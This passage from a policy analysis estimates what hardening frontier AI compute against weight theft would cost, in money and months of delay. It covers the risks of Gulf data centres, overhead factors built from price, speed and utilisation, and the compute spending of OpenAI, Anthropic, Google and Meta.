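Even the lowest premium, $25 million a year, costs more than the export conditions at a large site. Over twelve years at 6% interest, it is worth about $210 million today, which would use up nearly all the savings from halving the price of electricity. A developer could spend up to the same amount per 100 megawatts on defenses and break even if they persuaded insurers to lower the premium from 1% to 0.5%. It is uncertain whether insurers would give this discount, because a fortified building still depends on outside power lines.

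Spare capacity would cost even more. A service that runs in three equal zones can use only two-thirds of each if it must survive the loss of one, which gives a U of 1.5. To survive the loss of two, as happened to AWS in the UAE, it would need three times as many machines as its workload requires. In an emergency, a developer would do better to move the work to other countries and interrupt research jobs there to make room.

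Backing up data costs much less than keeping spare machines, but each copy of the weights could also be stolen. If a Gulf site running a finished model were destroyed, the developer would lose hardware and have its service interrupted, but would still have the weights elsewhere. If the site were training a model, the developer would also lose the work done since the last off-site backup.

In July, after the strikes, BIS cited the UAE's help in the war as one of its reasons for loosening the rules. The large Qatari approval followed in November.

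### Whether frontier weights belong in the Gulf

Supporters of the agreements argue that the United States needs foreign sites to stay ahead of China in total computing power. The Middle East Institute describes the competition as a "compute marathon" and sees the Gulf as the main place for American expansion abroad. BIS considers the Emirati safeguards good enough for close-ally treatment, citing the UAE's own export controls and the American export control officer BIS stations there. The business scholar Chiara Spina told The National that closer scrutiny could favor the UAE if it invests in "extremely safe" data centers.

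Christopher Chivvis and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment oppose moving the data centers abroad at all. In a 2025 Washington Post article that Combs quotes, written before the drone strikes, they warned that China might get access to the technology and called the move to a "conflict-prone region" a major error that would be hard to reverse. Winter-Levy later co-wrote the study that ranked the UAE first for returns, so the objection doesn't depend on the sites being unprofitable.

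Brookings is more open to foreign sites but lists risks that the export conditions barely address. A host government can use its own laws to force a company to disclose data or change how a site runs. It also gains leverage if American developers depend on sites they can't easily move. Brookings considers the risks greatest at facilities for developing frontier models, including those that run models for research. The Brookings project receives funding from Google's charitable arm, and Google is one of the eight approved companies in the UAE.

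The disagreement over storing weights in the Gulf is about which thieves a developer needs to guard against. Customer checks and limits on Chinese-owned companies make it harder for a rival to rent the chips, and American operators reduce the number of local staff who can reach the machines. These measures would not stop the host state, or a spy service working on its territory, from reaching the building. Confidential computing would hide the weights from an ordinary local operator, but not from someone who could mount a physical attack like TEE.fail. Based on the published conditions, the case for keeping weights that need SL5 out of the Gulf is therefore stronger. The unpublished requirements might change this, but a developer would need to see measures much closer to the SL5 draft.

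A developer could still use Gulf sites for models whose loss would matter less. Answering users from nearby reduces delay, while training can happen almost anywhere, so the developer could serve customers from Abu Dhabi and keep its newest models in the United States. It would then have two fleets that can't share all their work. If usage followed a daily pattern like DeepSeek's, U at the Gulf site would be at most about 1.23, and lower if batch jobs for the same older models, such as processing documents overnight, filled the quiet hours.

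## Total overhead as a share of frontier compute spending

The total cost of a 4% price premium or a 13% slowdown depends on how much a developer spends on computing and how much of that computing it hardens. For a developer that spends about $50 billion a year, as OpenAI plans to in 2026, the middle estimates are that hardening adds 10% to the compute bill if it covers only the weight enclave, 14% if it covers all research, and 26% if it also covers serving the public. The low estimates are 3–5%. The high estimates range from a 40% increase to slightly more than a doubling of the bill, but they assume the worst value for every input at once.

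### What the developers spend

OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, according to press figures in *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) by the research organization Epoch AI. For 2026, OpenAI committed to about $50 billion, roughly triple the year before (Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026)). The final figure could be higher. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that spending surged in the second half of the year. Revenue of roughly $36 billion and a cash burn of $45 billion imply total spending of about $81 billion, enough to cover more than $50 billion of computing.

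OpenAI's longer-term plans have also grown. In February 2026 the company gave investors a compute target of about $600 billion by 2030. A July presentation put computing power and infrastructure at about $856 billion for 2026–2030, though the two figures may not cover the same things (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*).

Anthropic's numbers come from its IPO prospectus. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). It spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023 (Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the 2026 total will be about $29 billion.

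Frontier compute spending is harder to estimate for Google and Meta because their AI labs share machines with search, advertising and cloud customers. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind uses about 46% of Google's working AI chips, with a plausible range of 32–67%, and that Meta Superintelligence Labs uses about half of Meta's. It counts chips in H100-equivalents, based on each chip's 8-bit arithmetic speed relative to an NVIDIA H100.

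| Developer | Compute in use at end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Plausible range | Yearly spending on compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | $16.3 billion in 2025, about $50 billion planned for 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Under about $14 billion at the end-2025 size |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | $6.8 billion in 2025, about $29 billion in 2026 |
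| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | About $12 billion at the end-2025 size |

The dollar figures for Google and Meta are rough conversions. Epoch AI estimates Google's cost at less than $1 per H100-equivalent hour, because Google designs most of its own chips and pays no cloud provider's margin. For Meta, the table uses the $1.34 an hour that Epoch AI assumes for rented capacity, although Meta owns most of its chips and probably pays less.

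Capital spending by the big cloud companies would be the wrong denominator. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects it at $770 billion for 2026, but that includes spending on ordinary cloud services and advertising systems. Some of it buys machines that the cloud companies rent to OpenAI and Anthropic, so adding it to those two developers' compute bills would count the same chips twice.

### How much of the computing needs protection

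OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between research and development (R&D) and inference. The financial accounts TechSpot describes suggest a slightly higher share for R&D. OpenAI's cost of revenue, which is mostly inference, was $7.5 billion, and $10.59 billion of its R&D spending went to Microsoft. If all the R&D money paid to Microsoft was for compute, R&D made up 59% of the combined $18.09 billion.

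Anthropic used about 60% of its compute for research in 2025, based on press reports of $4.1 billion for R&D and $2.7 billion for inference (Epoch AI). Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026, research, including Anthropic's own use of Claude, took at least 66% of its compute, paying customers at most 27%, and free users at most 7%.

Final training runs use a small share of research compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of it, or 7% of the company's cloud spending that year, went to the runs that produced released models. The rest of the R&D compute went to scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other work. Some of this work would still belong in the weight enclave, including reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data with the company's best model.

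Public serving complicates hardening because it puts copies of the weights on a large share of a developer's machines, including some that don't appear in the developer's bill. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on computing capacity that may be as much as a quarter the size of OpenAI's fleet. Hardening the training cluster does little to protect weights that also sit on thousands of ordinary servers, so a developer must either harden those servers too or serve the public with a model whose theft would matter less.

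The calculation below uses an illustrative developer that spends $50 billion a year. It devotes 60% of its compute to research, a share between OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and 40% to public serving. The split within research is an assumption: 20% of total compute for training protected models, 15% for internal inference, and 25% for experiments outside the enclave.

### The inputs

Each workload gets its own overhead factor, P × S × U, for price, running time and utilization. The inputs come from very different kinds of evidence:

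| Input | Value | Basis | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, low | 1.02 | Army Corps building costs applied to a large machine hall | Estimate |
| P, middle | 1.042 | AWS's GovCloud price for reserved B200 and B300 servers | Published price, for lighter protection |
| P, high | 1.20 | On-demand H100 servers in GovCloud | Inferred from third-party price lists |
| S, training | 1.11 and 1.13 | Tuned training on one server with eight B200s | Measured |
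| S, training, high | 1.27 | Fine-tuning with general-purpose tools on eight B300s | Measured |
| S, inference | 1.02 and 1.05 | Large models with patched software, which ranged from 1.02 to 1.08 | Measured |
| S, inference, high | 1.20 | Unpatched software, close to two results on an H100 | Measured on an older chip |
| U, low | 1.00 | A developer with more work than chips | Assumed |
| U, middle | 1.11 | A loss of 10% of useful hours | Assumed |
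| U, serving | 1.23 | DeepSeek's inference servers over one day | Calculated from one company's figures |
| U, high | 1.37 | Alibaba's guaranteed jobs without interruptible ones | Calculated, close to a worst case |

For training, the middle values give 1.042 × 1.13 × 1.11, or about 1.31. Some evidence supports two of the three inputs, and the third is a guess. If U were 1, the factor would be 1.18.

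The middle P is less well supported than it looks, because AWS's 4.2% premium and the 3.8–4.7% estimate for a hardened building cover different costs and agree only by coincidence. If a cloud provider charged for both, P would rise to 1.09 and the training factor to 1.37.

The same method gives these factors for all four workloads, with the inputs in the order P, S, U:

| Workload | Low | Middle | High |
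|---|---|---|---|
| Training in the enclave | 1.02 × 1.11 × 1.00 = 1.13 | 1.042 × 1.13 × 1.11 = 1.31 | 1.20 × 1.27 × 1.37 = 2.09 |
| Internal inference in the enclave | 1.02 × 1.02 × 1.00 = 1.04 | 1.042 × 1.05 × 1.11 = 1.21 | 1.20 × 1.20 × 1.37 = 1.97 |
| Experiments outside the enclave | 1.02 × 1.00 × 1.00 = 1.02 | 1.042 × 1.00 × 1.11 = 1.16 | 1.20 × 1.27 × 1.37 = 2.09 |
| Public serving | 1.00 × 1.02 × 1.00 = 1.02 | 1.00 × 1.05 × 1.23 = 1.29 | 1.20 × 1.20 × 1.37 = 1.97 |

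Experiments run inside the secure building but outside the weight enclave, so the low and middle cases assume they don't need confidential computing. In the high case, the developer also encrypts experiments to protect its research methods.

Public serving in the low and middle cases stays in an ordinary cloud region that adds no surcharge for confidential mode. U is high in the middle case because the serving machines can no longer run research jobs at night. Protection in both cases falls well short of SL5. A service for millions of customers sends out too much text to fit under a strict outbound bandwidth limit, so no overhead factor describes public serving at SL5.

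### Adding fixed costs and weighting by share

No frontier developer appears to have published its fixed costs for hardening, such as the isolated network and the code-signing system. The estimates here therefore assume fixed costs of $100 million a year in the low case, $500 million in the middle case and $2 billion in the high case.

Such costs have become much easier to afford as compute spending has grown. A $500 million bill would have exceeded Anthropic's entire compute spending in 2023, but it is 1.7% of the roughly $29 billion for 2026 and would be 1% of $50 billion.

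Each workload's extra cost is weighted by its share of compute. In the middle case, the enclave adds 0.20 × 31% for training and 0.15 × 21% for internal inference, which together come to about 9.4%. Fixed costs bring the total to about 10%.

| What the developer hardens | Share of compute | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave only (training and internal inference) | 35% | 3% ($1.7 billion) | 10% ($5.2 billion) | 40% ($20 billion) |
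| All research | 60% | 4% ($2.0 billion) | 14% ($7.1 billion) | 68% ($34 billion) |
| All research and public serving | 100% | 5% ($2.4 billion) | 26% ($13 billion) | 106% ($53 billion) |

The assumed split of research compute between protected training and experiments has little effect on the total. If protected training took only 7% of compute, as OpenAI's final runs did in 2024, and experiments took the difference, the middle estimate of total overhead for all research would fall from 14% to 12%.

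### Which input matters most

Utilization moves the total more than any other input. The table starts from the middle case with all research and public serving hardened, which comes to 26%, and changes one thing at a time:

| What changes | Range | Total overhead |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1.00 to 1.37 for every workload | 9–49% |
| S | Low to high values | 23–47% |
| P | Low to high values | 24–47% |
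| Coverage | Enclave only, or everything | 10–26% |
| Network detour for training | None, or the mixture-of-experts estimate | 26–35% |

An unfavorable value of P, S or U alone could raise the total overhead to nearly half of the original bill. If the developer hardens everything, only a better U could bring the overhead below 10%. A company with enough approved work to keep every machine busy would save about 17 percentage points, or $8.5 billion a year at this level of spending. It could save far less by negotiating a lower price or waiting for faster encryption.

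The last row covers the unmeasured overhead of routing traffic between servers through the CPUs. The rough two-server estimate of 0.9 extra seconds per step would raise S from 1.13 to 1.20 for the dense model and from 1.11 to 1.53 for the mixture-of-experts model, which has much shorter steps. The training factor would be 1.38 or 1.77, respectively, instead of 1.31. A real run uses thousands of servers, so neither factor is a reliable upper limit.

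Another gap is that all the measured values of S come from NVIDIA GPUs, while Anthropic also uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and AMD's GPUs. TPUs account for about half of the roughly $800 billion in computing deals that Tom's Hardware counts in Anthropic's filing. The middle case therefore may not describe the hardware that Anthropic, one of the two largest independent developers, is buying.

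### From percentages to months

Since developers' computing capacity grows quickly, an overhead can also be expressed as the time it takes growth to make up the loss:

**months of delay = 12 × ln(overhead factor) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)**

If compute grows fivefold a year, it grows about 14% a month and about 31% in two months. A developer that needs 1.31 times as much compute because of hardening would therefore have as much useful compute as it would have had two months earlier without hardening.

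Fivefold growth in compute capacity was realistic in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that capacity rose by a factor of 5.7 at Anthropic, 4.5 at OpenAI and 3.8 at Google DeepMind. Spending has grown more slowly than capacity because newer chips do more work per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that compute spending is now growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

Growth at these rates can't go on for long. If OpenAI spends $50 billion in 2026 and $856 billion over the five years to 2030, and its spending rises by the same proportion each year, that proportion is about 65%. The delay from a given overhead would then be much longer:

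| Overhead factor | Fivefold growth | Fourfold | Threefold | 1.65-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 (enclave only, middle case) | 0.7 months | 0.8 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 1.26 (research and serving, middle case) | 1.7 months | 2.0 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 1.31 (training alone, middle case) | 2.0 months | 2.3 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| 2.06 (research and serving, high case) | 5.4 months | 6.3 | 7.9 | 17 |

The last column somewhat overstates the delay because chips will keep delivering more computation per dollar, so computing capacity will grow faster than spending. Still, a developer that hardens its systems around 2029, near the SL5 task force's target, may lose more months than one that did so today with the same overhead.

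A constant overhead delays a developer only once. With an overhead factor of 1.31 and fivefold annual growth, the developer stays two months behind where it would otherwise have been. The gap widens if the factor rises, whether because a new chip generation encrypts less efficiently or because the rules get stricter.

### Why stalled work costs more than the formula shows

The conversion treats every overhead as missing GPU-hours, which a developer could replace by buying more GPUs, but more GPUs can't make up for some delays. Suppose a research team needs to run 20 experiments in sequence because each depends on the result of the one before. Each takes two days to run, and a new rule adds a one-day wait for approval before each experiment. The work then takes 60 days instead of 40. If the GPUs run other approved jobs during the waits, U stays at 1 and the formula doesn't count the 20-day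 delay.

OpenAI's two pauses in reinforcement learning stopped that training for 25 days, but the upper limit of 1.07 for their effect on U is equivalent to only about two weeks of growth at a fivefold annual rate. More GPUs could later make up the lost volume of work, but researchers would still have waited longer for their results.

Other delays, such as those from fitting a very large run into a single site or from a secure building that opens late, can't be calculated from an overhead factor. They can exceed the delay from the whole compute penalty in the middle case, so two months is closer to a minimum than to a forecast of how far hardening would set back a frontier developer.

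### Published estimates

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* gives the largest published sum, "tens of billions in funding" for the construction of full-scale SL5 data centers alone. Nevo, who worked on RAND's original security levels, wrote the proposal for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. It calls for the US government to study whether an SL5 data center is feasible, build small pilot sites for inference, and then lead the construction of full-scale sites that it would own.

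This figure covers whole facilities and, as far as the proposal shows, their chips. At $5 billion per 100 megawatts, $20–50 billion would buy 0.4 to 1 gigawatt of AI data center, compared with the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Hardening adds perhaps 4–10% to a site's initial price, so it would make up $0.8–5 billion of the total. Nevo's sum is therefore consistent with a small building premium, but it leaves out the running overhead, which would be larger. If OpenAI's five-year plan went ahead and hardening the enclave added 10%, the extra cost would be about $86 billion, mostly for additional GPU-hours.

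In RAND's later *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) rank the burdens of regulation qualitatively. They studied seven American security regimes, including those for the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, and interviewed experts. They expect government-enforced standards to impose the most significant costs on AI developers because the rules would be strict and would cover every developer of high-risk models. Conditions for selling to the federal government would be a medium burden, and an industry-run certification would be a light one.

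That ranking depends mainly on coverage and strictness, which also produce large differences in the calculation. A standard meant to stop thieves with a state's resources would put a developer in the middle or high columns. A light industry certification would probably resemble the low case, with confidential computing on patched software and little idle capacity.

The SL5 Task Force has published an estimate of how long activating SL5 would take, but not a price. The Institute for Security and Technology gives the time as three to six months. If frontier training had to stop throughout the switch, that alone would exceed the two months lost under the middle training factor. If old and new systems ran side by side, the developer would lose less time but would have to pay for both.

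Among the labs, OpenAI has come closest to publishing a percentage, with its 20% figure for monitoring inference. This monitoring guards against the models' own behavior, so it comes on top of the overhead counted here. In the illustrative budget, monitoring all internal inference would add 3 percentage points. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted heavy overhead from an air gap but gave no number.

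### A check against classified buildings

Defense construction gives a partial check. In the Army Corps of Engineers' example of a military headquarters with a secure area, stronger construction and security administration cost $3.2 million of a total of $10.2 million, or 31%. If hardening adds $190–500 million to the cost of a $5 billion AI data center, it makes up 4–9% of the finished price.

The gap arises because an AI site holds several billion dollars' worth of chips, while an office's contents cost little compared with the building. Without the chips, the premium on the data center building is 19–50%, a range that includes the headquarters' 46%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the lower data center figures come from the Corps' own cost model.

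Labor also accounts for a large share of the cost of classified work. In the Corps' model, security administration makes up about half of the added cost of a large secure area. Where staff are the main expense, as in an office of analysts, rules about access and escorts affect most of the budget. In an AI data center, staffing a secure area around the clock costs $3 million a year, which is only 0.3% of the yearly cost of a 100-megawatt site.

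AWS's prices for government customers are a more independent comparison, and their premiums of 4–20% cover the range used for P in the middle and high cases. Neither benchmark helps estimate S or U. Military offices don't run training jobs that lose a tenth of their speed to encrypted links, and they don't have spare computing capacity that they could rent to other companies overnight.

### The case that the burden is small

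Anthropic's accounts suggest that a company with strong demand could absorb the middle case. In the first half of 2026 it took in $16.29 billion and spent $2.38 billion on serving paying customers, leaving 85% of revenue. In the middle case, hardening would have raised that serving cost by 29%, or about $690 million, leaving 81%. In the high case, serving would have cost 1.97 times as much, leaving 71%.

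Frontier budgets also change for other reasons by more than the middle overhead estimate of 26%. OpenAI's compute plan grew by 43% in five months, although part of that may be a change in definition. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 to $2.08 between early 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. In September 2026 its new Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, according to the company. One such improvement would more than offset the 26% overhead, because the task would still cost only about 76% as much as before (0.60 × 1.26).

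Supporters of hardening can also point to the time a developer would lose through theft. The best models with published weights have trailed the best closed models by about four months in 2026, according to Epoch AI. A rival state that stole a frontier model would immediately erase a lead of that size, while the enclave's middle overhead would delay the developer by less than one month at fivefold growth.

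Rules that apply to every developer would further reduce the competitive disadvantage of investing in security. Nevo argues that a company that alone invests heavily in security falls behind its rivals. IAPS adds that private firms underinvest because they don't bear all the harm a breach does to society. A common standard would slow American competitors equally but wouldn't slow developers in China.

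### The case that it is prohibitive

Anthropic's customer demand exceeds its available compute, and the company buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to its prospectus. The calculation of its margin instead assumes that it can buy more compute whenever it needs it. With a fixed number of chips, a serving factor of 1.29 means that Anthropic can handle 22% fewer requests. If revenue fell in proportion, the company would have lost about $3.7 billion in revenue in six months, more than five times the $690 million of extra cost. It could avoid some of the loss by cutting free access, which uses at most $640 million of compute, or by taking chips from research.

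Isolation would also make it harder for Anthropic to move scarce chips to where they are most useful. The company runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", which lets it shift capacity between training, research and customers. An enclave would fix part of that capacity in place. A chip shortage makes idle machines less likely, since there is always work waiting to run, but it also makes each idle hour a greater loss, and a chip behind the wrong security boundary can't run the most valuable work.

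Existing contracts narrow the choices further. Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon minimum amounts whether or not it uses the machines, and it can't leave early unless the provider seriously breaches the contract. If those companies' sites aren't hardened, Anthropic would have to use them for less sensitive work and pay for secure capacity elsewhere. Its deal with SpaceXAI is more flexible, since either side can end it on 90 days' notice after early 2027, but it is worth up to $120.5 billion, only about 15% of the total.

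The objection is strongest at SL5, because a developer that put its best model behind a strict bandwidth limit could no longer sell it widely and would have to fund it with revenue from weaker models or with money from investors or the government. The lost sales could easily exceed the cost of the compute overhead, and they would occur even if encryption added no overhead and every GPU stayed busy.

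People on both sides could accept the measured values of S and P, since a few percent on either changes the result by only a few points. They disagree about how quickly a company can approve code and data, which drives U and determines how long researchers wait for results. They also disagree about coverage. Those who expect a company to use its best model mainly for its own research will start from the 10% row, while those who expect it to depend on millions of customers will start from 26% and add the lost sales. Finally, the delay depends on growth in computing, since the 1.31 factor amounts to two months if computing keeps growing fivefold a year and nearly three if growth slows to threefold.
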